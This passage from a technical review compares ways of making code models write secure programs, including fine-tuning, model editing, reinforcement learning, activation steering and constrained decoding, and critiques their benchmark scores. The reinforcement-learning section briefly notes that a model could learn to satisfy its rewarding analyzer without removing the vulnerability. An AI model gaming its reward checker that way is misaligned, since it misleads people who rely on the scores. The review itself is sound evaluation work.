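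These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues compared three formulas and seven strengths on the same 17 scenarios used for the headline results, then chose the combination with the best average. With so few scenarios, each is worth 5.9 points, and at the low temperature they used, a model tends to write much the same program every time. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 16-point rise in pass@1 is therefore equivalent to passing fewer than three more scenarios.

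The study's main advantage is that it reran SVEN, SafeCoder, DeepGuard and two decoding methods on the same base models, prompts and oracle, so their scores can be compared directly. SecVecCoder had the highest secure-pass@1 on five models, but on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SafeCoder scored 79.3% and SecVecCoder scored 68.2%.

Comparisons across papers are riskier, even with the same benchmark. The rerun reproduced DeepGuard's published secure-pass@1 to within two points on all four shared models. But SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 52.7% in the tests by Huang and colleagues and 77.9% in those by Wang and colleagues. Adding or removing one scenario can't explain a 25-point gap, so the two groups must have trained or prompted SafeCoder differently.

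### Editing a small part of the model

Model editing aims to implant a specific behaviour by changing only a small subset of the weights. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 710 of SVEN's pairs into edits. Each edit gives the model up to 150 tokens of the code before a fix and teaches it to produce the next 50 tokens of the secure version. UltraEdit, one of the methods tested, calculates the weight change directly instead of training step by step, and takes less than two minutes.

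Sun and colleagues first measured security and function on separate datasets. An editing method called DINM raised Llama 3.1 8B's security rate from 67.7% to 79.2%, averaged over three temperatures. At the lowest temperature, the same edit cut its HumanEval pass@1 from 38.1% to 24.0%. UltraEdit usually did less damage, so they built a second stage on top of it, called SafeEdit, which trains the edited model on general coding examples with the loss

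```
loss = ordinary loss on general code
       + 0.001 × squared distance of the edited weights from their values after editing
```

The second term stops the general training from undoing the edit.

SafeEdit was then scored on all 91 CodeGuard+ prompts, with a program counted as secure only if both CodeQL and SonarQube passed it. Averaged over eight models, pass@1 rose from 76.0% to 79.4% and secure-pass@1 from 44.3% to 50.3%. Dividing average secure-pass@1 by average pass@1 gives a pooled conditional score, the share of working programs that are also secure, of 58% before SafeEdit and 63% after. About two thirds of the six-point gain in secure-pass@1 therefore came from security and one third from function. Every model improved, by amounts ranging from 2.8 points on Llama 3.2 3B to 9.2 points on one of the two StarCoder models.

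It is unclear how much of this the edits caused. The CodeGuard+ results include the base models, SafeEdit and a decoding method, but no model with the edit alone or the general training alone. Extra training on good code could improve function, and perhaps security, without any edit. The scores also aren't comparable with those in the tables above, because the additional prompts and the second analyzer make the test harder. Unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has a secure-pass@1 of 45.2% here and 66.5% in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

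### Weaknesses absent from training

SVEN's pairs cover nine CWEs, so a model trained on them might learn to write parameterised queries without, for example, learning to set file permissions safely. Huang et al. and Wang et al. both test this on 12 CodeGuard+ scenarios from four other CWEs: improper input validation, buffer overflow, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) and incorrect permissions.

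Huang and colleagues report only the conditional score for these scenarios. It stays high, and they conclude that DeepGuard generalises. The rerun by Wang and colleagues gives secure-pass@1 as well:

| secure-pass@1, other CWEs | Base | SVEN | SafeCoder | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 73.3% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 37.0% | 75.8% |
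| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.5% | 63.7% | 83.0% | 39.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 51.3% | 64.7% | 63.3% | 48.7% | 68.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 44.2% | 45.3% | 76.0% | 36.0% | 56.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 46.7% | 54.7% | 78.3% | 29.3% | 48.7% |

DeepGuard scores below the base model on five of the six. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, it raised the share of working programs that were secure from 91% to 100%, but lowered the share of programs that worked from 63.3% to 39.0%. The conditional score measures only the first change, so on its own it would make DeepGuard look successful.

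SecVecCoder improved all six models, but mostly by getting them to write more working code. Under the split used above, about 92% of its total gain on these scenarios came from function, compared with 11% on the CWEs it had trained on. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, pass@1 rose from 80% to 100% while the conditional score stayed at about 92%. On StarCoder2-7B, pass@1 rose from 47.5% to 60.0% and the conditional score fell from 98.3% to 81.2%. Users still get more programs that are both working and secure, but there is little sign here that the models learned general lessons about security.

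The cause of the improvement in functional correctness is uncertain. Training and test prompts share a template, so the models may have become used to the format. That can't explain the whole improvement, because subtracting the insecure vector, without adding anything, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 on the trained CWEs from 81.2% to 96.0%.

SafeCoder's strong results in this table are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look, because its own training data include examples of every CWE tested except input validation, or three of the four.

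Sun and colleagues used a broader set of 17 unseen CWEs but measured only the security rate on it. UltraEdit produced the largest improvement, raising CodeGen-6B's security rate from 54.9% to 78.9% at the highest temperature. At the same temperature, that model's HumanEval pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 2.5%, so much of the apparent improvement may come from broken code.

### Rewarding function and security together

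Reinforcement learning can reward a program directly for passing functional tests. In REAL, the method of Yao and colleagues, the reward is the average of the share of functional tests passed and a security score, which is 1 if a static analyzer finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

A weighted sum like this does less harm as a reward than as a joint score, because only a program that both works and is secure earns the maximum, and training keeps pushing the model towards that maximum.

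Yao and colleagues built the analyzer themselves. It traces whether user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command, without a safeguard on the way. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 655 tasks from their own extension of SeCodePLT and tested it on 164 others. (Dai and colleagues' extension has the same name, SecCodePLT+, but is a different dataset.) Their joint pass rate is in effect secure-pass@1, and dividing it by pass@1 gives the conditional score:

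| Training | pass@1 | Conditional score | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 37% | 11.0% |
| Reward for function only | 78.1% | 37% | 28.7% |
| Reward for security only | 34.2% | 84% | 28.7% |
| Both rewards | 75.6% | 81% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning on secure solutions | 86.6% | 54% | 46.3% |

Each reward on its own leads to the same secure-pass@1. One makes more code work but doesn't change the share of working code that is vulnerable, while the other makes the working code safer. Using both rewards together achieves both effects, and of the 51-point gain over the base model, 27 points come from function and 24 from security.

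On a second set of 85 database tasks, rewarding function alone reduced the share of programs without a detected injection flaw from 88.2% to 5.9%, and secure-pass@1 from 58.8% to 3.5%. Rewarding both function and security raised secure-pass@1 to 85.9%.

These are the largest gains of any method in this group, but the evaluation favours the method because the same analyzer supplies both the reward and the final score. A model that learned to satisfy the analyzer's rules without removing the danger would still score well. The test tasks also resemble the training tasks. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions nearly triples pass@1, which suggests that much of the functional gain comes from learning what these tasks require. When Yao and colleagues used security tests as the reward instead of the analyzer, the model reached only 31.7%, and they conclude that program analysis provides a better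 reward. But the analyzer scored both models, which favours the one trained on it.

A joint reward also needs tasks on which the model makes security mistakes. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward with 60% weight on function and 40% on a Bandit scan. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found nothing wrong with any model's programs, so the security part of the reward couldn't distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

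Two other reinforcement learning studies score their models with CWEval's dynamic tests, which are independent of their rewards, and report smaller gains. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to mark the tokens that implement a safeguard and rewards those tokens individually. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, the method spreads a penalty over the whole program. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, secure-pass@1 rose from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++ and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. Standard reinforcement learning without the token rewards gave 26.9% and 45.8%. The main results omit pass@1 and the conditional score, so they don't show whether the gain came from function or security.

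Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, consider tests too expensive to write for their 24,000 training prompts. Their method, SecCoderX, compares each new program with the one the model wrote before training. A trained vulnerability detector assesses security, and other reward terms favor similar length and structure. By their formula, a correctly formatted empty program earns about −3, an unchanged vulnerable program earns 2, and a secure program with nearly the same structure earns close to 8, so deleting the code scores worse than leaving the flaw in place. But the reward doesn't measure whether the original program worked, so it also encourages the model to keep old functional bugs.

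Wu, Du and colleagues report a score similar to SAFE, except that it credits each secure program in direct proportion to the share of functional tests it passes. On CWEval, the score rose from 32.9% to 34.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 30.4% to 34.3% for the 3B version, but fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama-7B. The 7B Qwen model's gain came from security, since its average share of functional tests passed fell from 60.2% to 56.1%. On CyberSecEval, the score rose by three to five points for all three models, but that benchmark has no functional tests, so a language model judged whether the code was functionally correct.

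## Experiments that steer activations

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes while it writes code, without changing the model's weights. It needs little preparation, and one method works with as few as 50 pairs of secure and insecure programs. In studies so far, steering usually raises the share of programs that are both working and secure, but the gain varies widely between models and types of weakness.

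### From pairs of programs to a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer receives a vector for the token (4,096 numbers in this model), adds its own output to it and passes the result to the next layer. Steering changes the numbers in these vectors, which are called activations.

To find a direction for security, researchers run the model on secure and insecure versions of the same programs, record the activations at one layer and subtract the averages:

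```
v = average activation on secure code − average activation on insecure code
```

The two versions do the same job in the same language, so most of what they have in common cancels out. While the model writes new code, the software adds a multiple of v at the same layer:

```
new activation = old activation + α × v
```

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and averaged (0.6, 0.2) on secure code and (0.1, 0.3) on insecure code. Then v is the difference, (0.5, −0.1), and adding it with α = 1 changes an activation of (1.0, 0.4) to (1.5, 0.3). A larger α moves the activation further in the same direction, and a negative α moves it towards insecure code.

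This can only work if the activations contain information about security that the model doesn't already use. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found evidence that they do. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B whether a program had a particular weakness, it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's activations on the same kind of question was right 79% of the time.

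### One direction for every weakness

SCS-Code, published by Wendlinger and colleagues in March 2026, uses a single vector for all weaknesses and programming languages. To compute it, they show the model a secure and an insecure Python program, labelled A and B in random order, and ask it to choose one. They fill in the secure program's letter as the answer and record the activation at that token, then do the same with the insecure program's letter. The vector is the average difference between the two activations, and adding more than 50 pairs of programs hardly changes it.

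They then choose the layer where adding the vector most often changes the model's choice between A and B. This is layer 12 or 13 for most models and layer 15 for StarCoder2. During generation, they add the vector at that layer to every token, including prompt tokens, with α = 1.

These experiments tested six models on CodeGuard+'s 91 prompts, with CodeQL and Sonar as the security oracle. The table splits each change in secure-pass@1 into a part from function and a part from security, as for the fine-tuned models, and uses the pooled conditional score.

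| Unsteered → steered | pass@1 | Conditional score | secure-pass@1 | From function | From security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1% | 62.4 → 65.7% | 33.0 → 34.9% | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8% | 65.5 → 67.1% | 49.7 → 52.9% | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 → 76.5% | 60.4 → 63.7% | 44.2 → 48.7% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 → 84.4% | 65.8 → 71.4% | 52.8 → 60.3% | +2.8 | +4.7 |
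| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 → 65.7% | 61.8 → 73.4% | 42.1 → 48.2% | −1.6 | +7.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 → 72.9% | 62.3 → 63.6% | 45.5 → 46.4% | −0.1 | +1.0 |

The method has its intended effect on CodeLlama, making a much larger share of its working programs secure with a small loss of function. Llama 3.1's joint score rises mostly because the model writes more code that works. Its conditional score barely changes, especially in the version Wendlinger and colleagues report, an average over tasks that rises from 61.5% to 61.9%. StarCoder2's gain is within the error margins.

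Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that models specialised in code typically lose some function when they gain security. Only CodeLlama clearly does so here, and DeepSeek-Coder, another code model, has the largest rise in pass@1. DeepSeek-Coder's security vector has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with a vector for functional correctness, which the researchers built from working and deliberately broken programs. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This overlap might explain why security and function improved together, but both also improved in Llama 3.1, where the similarity is only 0.02.

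Two controls test whether the vector represents security. Random vectors of the same length left Llama 3.1's secure-pass@1 at 49.0%, so disturbing the activations is not enough to produce the gain. Subtracting the security vector, which should make the code worse, lowered secure-pass@1 by 7.1 points on Mistral and 5.5 on DeepSeek-Coder. On Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, the score rose by a little under a point, which could be chance, so the controls give weaker support for those two models.

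The steering strength, α, also matters. In a separate series of runs on Llama 3.1, tripling α raised SVEN-SR from 66.5% to 67.4% but lowered secure-pass@1 from 52.9% to 48.4%, slightly below the unsteered model's 49.3%. A researcher who tuned α on SVEN-SR alone would have chosen the larger value.

### Steering and its rivals on the same base models

Wendlinger and colleagues also compared steering to SafeCoder and constrained decoding, running each method alone and in combination with steering. All figures are secure-pass@1.

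| Benchmark and base model | Rival | Base | Rival alone | Steering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+, Llama 3.1 8B | Constrained decoding | 49.7% | 59.2% | 52.9% | 61.6% |
| CodeGuard+, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Constrained decoding | 52.8% | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| CodeGuard+, CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 42.1% | 25.5% | 48.2% | 28.3% |
| CodeGuard+, Mistral-7B | SafeCoder | 44.2% | 49.0% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
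| CWEval, Llama 3.1 8B | Constrained decoding | 13.6% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| CWEval, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Constrained decoding | 16.8% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| CWEval, CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 19.0% | 4.6% | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| CWEval, Mistral-7B | SafeCoder | 17.0% | 12.1% | 18.9% | 13.7% |

This report uses 48.7% for steered Mistral on CodeGuard+, a figure from the paper's separate steering results. The paper's comparison lists 42.2%, but that whole row repeats the results of unsteered CodeLlama. Using 48.7% turns SafeCoder's apparent seven-point lead into a tie.

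On CodeLlama, SafeCoder has a higher security rate than steering (79.8% against 72.0%), yet only a quarter of its programs both work and are secure. The loss is entirely due to fewer programs working, as SafeCoder's pass@1 is 35.0%, about half that of unmodified CodeLlama. Among the programs that work, the secure share is almost the same for SafeCoder (73%) as for steering.

The test format may explain part of SafeCoder's loss on CodeLlama. SafeCoder trains a model to follow instructions, but CodeGuard+ gives it an unfinished program to continue. A model trained on instructions may do this badly for reasons unrelated to security training. Format can't easily explain the whole loss, though, because the Mistral version of SafeCoder was given the same prompts and reached a pass@1 of 65.6%, less than eight points below its base model. Testing an ordinary instruction-tuned CodeLlama on these prompts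 would show how much the format lowers the score, but the comparison doesn't include one. The CodeLlama result is therefore poor evidence that steering is better than fine-tuning in general. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SafeCoder outscored every other method that Wang and colleagues tried.

Constrained decoding scores higher than steering on CodeGuard+, by six points on Llama 3.1 and two on DeepSeek-Coder. However, it requires a person to write conditions suited to the task, whereas SCS-Code uses the same vector for every prompt. Some of the lead may come from beam sampling, which constrained decoding uses. In tests by Fu and colleagues, beam sampling alone improved CodeGen-2.7B more than SVEN did. On CWEval, which uses tests to determine whether a program is secure, the difference between constrained decoding and steering is within the error margins.

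On Llama 3.1, adding steering to constrained decoding raised scores by another 2.4 points on CodeGuard+ and 1.5 on CWEval. On DeepSeek-Coder, the differences were within the error margins on both benchmarks. On CodeLlama, where SafeCoder had broken the generated code, adding steering raised its score by about three points, but the result was still far below the unmodified model.

The gains on CWEval are only one to three points, but CWEval is a harder test of the vector because it covers five languages and the vector comes only from Python programs. Pass@1 fell slightly for the three models other than Llama 3.1, so their gains came entirely from security.

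### Steering only when the code looks risky

SCS-Code steers every token with the same strength, even where no vulnerability is possible. Mixture of Corrections, an earlier method by Yu, Mangal and colleagues, is designed to limit the steering. It has one vector and one classifier for each of the nine CWEs in SVEN's training data. The classifiers run on the model's activations as it generates code, and the method adds a vector only when the matching classifier flags a risk. It also makes the additions weaker as the program gets longer.

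They removed each safeguard in turn on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. CodeQL judged security on SVEN's scenarios, while HumanEval measured function.

| | Security rate | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Steering with both safeguards | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Steering whether or not there is a risk | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Steering without weakening over time | 85.8% | 69.6% |

Steering without the gradual weakening gives the highest security rate, but the model then solves over ten percentage points fewer HumanEval problems than it does with no steering. Yu, Mangal and colleagues explain that the additions to the activations accumulate as the program gets longer, eventually making the output less meaningful.

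No single version of the method achieved both the 8.9-point gain in security and the 2.1-point gain in function that the paper's summary reports for this model. The version with the 8.9-point gain, which computes its vectors with a small neural network, raised the HumanEval score by 1.3 points. On the 3B and 14B models, the security rate rose by at most 1.2 points.

The study also reports beating SVEN, but the 7B model scored only 65.0% on security with the SVEN prefix trained for the comparison, well below the unmodified model. A prefix that makes code less secure was probably not trained properly, so the result is weak evidence about SVEN. Like SVEN's original tests, the study measures security and function on different programs, so it gives no joint score and may miss cases where steering breaks security-sensitive code.

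### DuoSteer and its two directions

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (August 2026) proposes DuoSteer, a method that pushes a model's activations towards security and adds a second push to repair any damage this does to function. It works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024.

To find the heads that matter for a weakness, the researchers set each head's output to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for a secure program over its vulnerable counterpart changed. If the preference dropped, the head was supporting secure code. They tested the 256 heads whose activations best predicted whether a program was secure. Among these, how well a head predicted security had almost no relation to the effect of zeroing it. A direction can therefore be easy to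 read from the activations but have little influence on what the model writes.

The safety vector comes from pairs of secure and vulnerable programs that the model wrote for the same prompt. The correctness vector comes from pairs in which both programs pass CodeQL but only one does what the task asks, so that the difference doesn't also include security. Each vector has its own set of heads and its own strength:

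```
at safety heads:       output ← output + α_s × (safety vector / σ)
at correctness heads:  output ← output + α_c × (correctness vector / σ)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output, and a head in both sets gets both additions.

The table compares DuoSteer on Llama 3.1 8B with the safety vector alone, fine-tuning, and prompts that list pitfalls for the relevant weakness. Each cell gives the share of programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable, then the share that GPT-4.1 judged correct.

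| Vulnerable / correct, % | Base | Safety vector only | DuoSteer | Fine-tuning | Prompt hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9 / 72.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 15.7 / 86.3 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 25.5 / 13.7 |
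| Certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 9.8 / 33.3 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7 / 58.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 11.8 / 15.7 |

On code injection, the safety vector alone cut the vulnerability rate by 18 percentage points, but correctness fell from 25.5% to 9.8%. Adding the correctness vector raised correctness above its starting point and kept most of the security gain. The result was better for unsafe deserialization, where no steered program was vulnerable, so the 94.1% judged correct were also secure. At most 35.3% of the base model's programs could have been both correct and secure.

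Both versions of steering removed only a few path traversal vulnerabilities and lowered correctness by more than ten points. The researchers attribute the difference from deserialization to the training pairs. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the secure program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one, so the differences between activations presumably point in similar directions. In 64% of the path traversal pairs, they found no single kind of repair, and averaging many unrelated changes may leave little that is useful. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, which covered only five weaknesses.

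The study ranks the methods by the product of the two rates. This product is exact only for DuoSteer on deserialization. Elsewhere, the true joint rate can lie anywhere between the bounds set by the two rates. These bounds place DuoSteer above both the base model and fine-tuning on cross-site scripting, certificate checks and deserialization, three of the five weaknesses. They place it above the prompt hints only on certificate checks and deserialization. On cross-site scripting, DuoSteer's joint rate is between 78.4% and 82.3%, and the hints' joint rate is between 70.6% and 84.3%.

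The test sets are small, with 70 questions for path traversal and 51 for each of the other weaknesses. Each question produced one program, so a single program changes a score by about two percentage points. The researchers also chose the number of heads and the strengths separately for each weakness, using the same questions they report results on. This favours DuoSteer over the base model, which has no settings to choose.

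To see how much the tuning mattered, they chose the settings again on 100 other program pairs per weakness. DuoSteer still beat the base model on four of five weaknesses. The deserialization result stayed the same, and the product for cross-site scripting fell only from 79.1% to 75.9%. But the gain on code injection shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9, which is about half a program, and the score on path traversal remained below the base model's. They ran this check only on Llama.

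The decoding method affects the headline figure more than the tuning does. In the main results, the model always picks the most likely token. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead, the product for deserialization was 39.6% with DuoSteer and 9.7% without it. Steering still quadrupled the score, but no longer brought it close to perfect. For cross-site scripting, the score with DuoSteer stayed high, at 74.1%.

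Another check replaced GPT-4.1's verdicts with unit tests, which exist for three of the weaknesses. The share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for deserialization and fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting. Both changes agree with those found using GPT-4.1's verdicts.

The fine-tuning baseline is weaker than the methods in the previous section. The researchers trained all of the model's weights for one pass over 5,000 secure, correct programs that the model had written, and no vulnerable ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, such training had done little to separate secure from vulnerable code. Here it made cross-site scripting and certificate errors more common and lowered correctness on four weaknesses. DuoSteer's lead over this baseline doesn't show that it would beat a method such as SafeCoder.

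On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the product rose by 5 to 20 points for all five weaknesses, including path traversal. Only the gain on cross-site scripting is clearly larger than chance would produce. The study has no fine-tuning or prompting results for this model.

### A shared direction for cryptographic code

Steering is laborious if each type of weakness needs its own vectors and settings, and nobody can prepare them for a weakness they haven't anticipated. In October 2026, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues tested whether quite different repairs can share a vector, in *Many Repairs, One Direction*. They studied ten ways of misusing cryptographic functions in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The repairs include replacing the broken hash function SHA-1 with SHA-256, lengthening an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, and generating a key at random instead of writing it into the program.

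One experiment used 48,000 matched pairs of programs to compute how each repair changes a model's activations. Repairs of the same kind changed the activations in similar ways across languages, while the changes from different kinds of repair were only slightly similar. The largest group's average change was 14 to 22 times the size of the smallest group's, so a plain average of the changes would mostly reflect a few kinds of repair.

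The CrypSteer method first scales all the changes to the same length. It then looks for a line through the origin that lies close to as many of them as possible, and chooses the direction along that line that agrees with repairs in the most categories. Each model gets one vector for all languages and misuses.

They generated 6,000 programs per model with and without steering:

| Unsteered → steered | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
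|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1 → 77.1% | 72.7 → 69.5% | 47.5 → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 → 56.7% | 37.9 → 39.3% | 21.3 → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 → 67.0% | 74.7 → 72.0% | 44.8 → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 → 69.5% | 73.8 → 72.2% | 50.6 → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 → 68.7% | 89.1 → 86.9% | 55.8 → 60.9% |

The last column is a joint score, but "valid" is a weaker standard than passing functional tests. A program is valid if it compiles, calls the right cryptographic functions with suitable arguments and connects them in a sensible order. Nobody ran the programs to check whether they could decrypt what they had encrypted. The prompts did not specify the programs' inputs and outputs, and only 76 of the 500 programs that Lu and colleagues reviewed were suitable for reusable functional tests.

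By this standard, steering helped every model, although Qwen2.5-Coder's gain of 2.3 points is not reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The joint gains were at most about half the security gains, except on Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, where they were about two thirds or more. Some of the additional secure programs were not valid, and the share of valid programs fell on four models. Doubling the steering strength lowered the joint score on four models.

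The clearest evidence that different misuses share a direction comes from a test in which Lu and colleagues recomputed the vector without any examples of one misuse, then tested it on that misuse. Averaged over all ten misuses, the share of secure programs still rose by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and the joint score by 1.6 to 8.6 points. SecVecCoder, by contrast, improved on unfamiliar weaknesses mostly because its models wrote more working code. However, the ten misuses are more alike than, say, SQL injection and a buffer overflow, since most are a poor choice of algorithm, parameter or source of randomness. DuoSteer's failure on path traversal suggests that repairs requiring new logic may be harder to capture in a vector.

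Lu and colleagues also rebuilt SCS-Code's vector from their own program pairs and used it at the same layer and strength as CrypSteer's. The two methods' joint scores differed reliably only on DeepSeek-Coder, where CrypSteer scored 60.9% and SCS-Code scored 55.0%, slightly below the score without steering. DeepSeek-Coder had gained more from SCS-Code than any other model in the tests by Wendlinger and colleagues, who chose the layer to suit their own vector. A steering method's rank can therefore depend on its settings as well as its vector.

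### How steering ranks against fine-tuning

Steering and fine-tuning can be compared directly on joint scores for three base models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, steering ties with SafeCoder on CodeGuard+ and beats it by almost seven points on CWEval. Steering also wins on CodeLlama-7B, though the doubt about the test format applies to that result. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beats ordinary fine-tuning for three of five weaknesses. Steering thus does at least as well as the older fine-tuning methods on these models.

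None of the steering studies includes the stronger methods from 2026, such as SecVecCoder, SafeEdit or reinforcement learning with a joint reward. SafeEdit allows the closest comparison, because Sun and colleagues used the same 91 CodeGuard+ prompts and the same two analyzers as Wendlinger and colleagues. SafeEdit raised secure-pass@1 by an average of 6.0 points across eight models, while SCS-Code raised it by an average of 4.0 points across six. The models and sampling settings differ, so the two-point gap doesn't establish which method is better.

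SecVecCoder's gain on StarCoder2-7B looks larger, at 12 points against one for SCS-Code. But SecVecCoder's figure comes from 17 scenarios that cover only trained weaknesses, while SCS-Code's comes from prompts for 34 CWEs and a barely tuned vector. If a team can train a model for known weaknesses, the current evidence favours the newer fine-tuning methods. Steering is easier to try because it needs few examples and no training run, and the team can change its strength or switch it off for each request.

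The largest model in these steering experiments has 16 billion parameters, so the ranking may differ for the much larger commercial models.

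## Experiments with decoding, prompts, retrieval and test feedback

Without retraining or steering a model, a developer can change how the software picks tokens, what the prompt contains, and what happens to a finished draft. Most of the methods below raised the joint score, but some rely on information that ordinary users lack, such as the name of the likely weakness or a set of security tests.

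### Constrained decoding

For each of CodeGuard+'s 91 prompts, Fu and colleagues wrote constraints, which are phrases that the program must contain or avoid. For the prompt about serving images from a folder, the program must contain `send_from_directory` and must not contain `send_file` or `os.path.join`. Some constraints are templates to fill in, such as `if (i >= 0 && i < size)` for code that reads from an array.

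Their main method, constrained beam sampling, writes the program from left to right while keeping 25 partial programs, called beams. It repeats three steps for each new token:

1. The decoder extends the beams with tokens drawn from the model's probabilities, leaving out any token that could lead to a forbidden phrase.
2. It creates further candidates by forcing the next token of a required phrase onto the beams.
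3. It groups the candidates by how much of the required phrases they already contain, then picks the most likely ones from each group until it has 25.

The grouping is needed because a forced token is often improbable. If the decoder ranked all candidates by probability alone, it would usually drop those containing forced tokens before they completed the phrase.

Some outputs still miss a constraint. Fu and colleagues discarded these and continued until they had ten valid programs for a prompt or had generated 100 in total.

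In these 2024 experiments, CodeGen-2.7B reached a secure-pass@1 of 51.3% with constraints, while SVEN reached 36.3% using beam sampling without constraints. The table shows each model's results for beam sampling without and with constraints. The conditional score is the pooled version.

| Unconstrained → constrained | pass@1 | Conditional score | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4 → 61.1% | 55 → 84% | 33.8 → 51.3% |
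| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 55.2 → 54.2% | 66 → 85% | 36.3 → 46.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6 → 70.8% | 59 → 84% | 46.1 → 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 78.4 → 76.2% | 64 → 78% | 50.5 → 59.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.2 → 72.2% | 61 → 81% | 49.9 → 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 80.7 → 71.9% | 58 → 81% | 46.6 → 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7 → 69.8% | 60 → 87% | 49.0 → 60.9% |

CodeGen gained 17 points on the joint score with almost no loss of function. The other models without SVEN gained 9 to 13 points on the joint score, though they lost between 2 and 12 points of function. In later tests, constraints combined well with steering on one model, but adding SVEN's prefix to the constraints made CodeGen worse.

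The people who wrote the constraints needed only basic security training, but they knew which weakness each prompt was designed to provoke. A user who knows the task calls for `send_from_directory` could ask for it in the prompt. The experiments don't include a prompt that gives the same advice in words, so they can't show how much the special decoder adds beyond prompting.

Forbidden phrases alone also don't prevent a model from deleting code. The constraints for the `unsubscribe` prompt only ban ways of joining a variable into a string, so an empty function satisfies all of them. Required phrases make it harder to satisfy the constraints this way.

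Fu and colleagues also tried the MuCoLa decoder, which starts with a complete sequence of tokens and repeatedly adjusts all of them to fit the constraints. On StarCoder2-3B, it had the highest conditional score of any decoder tested, but only 46.1% of its programs worked. Its secure-pass@1 was 39.6%, below the 46.1% for beam sampling without constraints. Among other problems, it had difficulty distinguishing similar punctuation, such as square and round brackets, a distinction that matters far more in code than in prose.

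### Retrieving security knowledge with RESCUE and SEEK

Retrieval must start from the task description, which describes what the code should do but rarely what could go wrong. A search for similar text therefore tends to find programs with the same purpose rather than programs with the same weakness.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) starts from 704 vulnerable programs and their fixes. For each CWE, a language model condenses the examples into guidelines and a description of typical causes. Program analysis then shortens the examples from about 90 lines to 17 by keeping only the statements connected to the fix.

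For each new task, the model writes a draft and describes what might make the code vulnerable. RESCUE uses this description and the library functions called in the draft to select up to four CWEs, then searches their secure examples for the best match. The model then writes its final program with that example and the guidelines in the prompt.

*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) attaches 964 fixes to a graph of 969 CWEs, which records relations such as one weakness being a narrower form of another. A planning model predicts which weaknesses the task could lead to and writes a short vulnerable snippet for each. SEEK searches only the fixes attached to a predicted CWE and its subtypes. The model then removes irrelevant results and can trigger one new prediction. If nothing useful remains, the generator receives the original prompt.

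Both studies used a 94-prompt version of CodeGuard+ with CodeQL as the security oracle.

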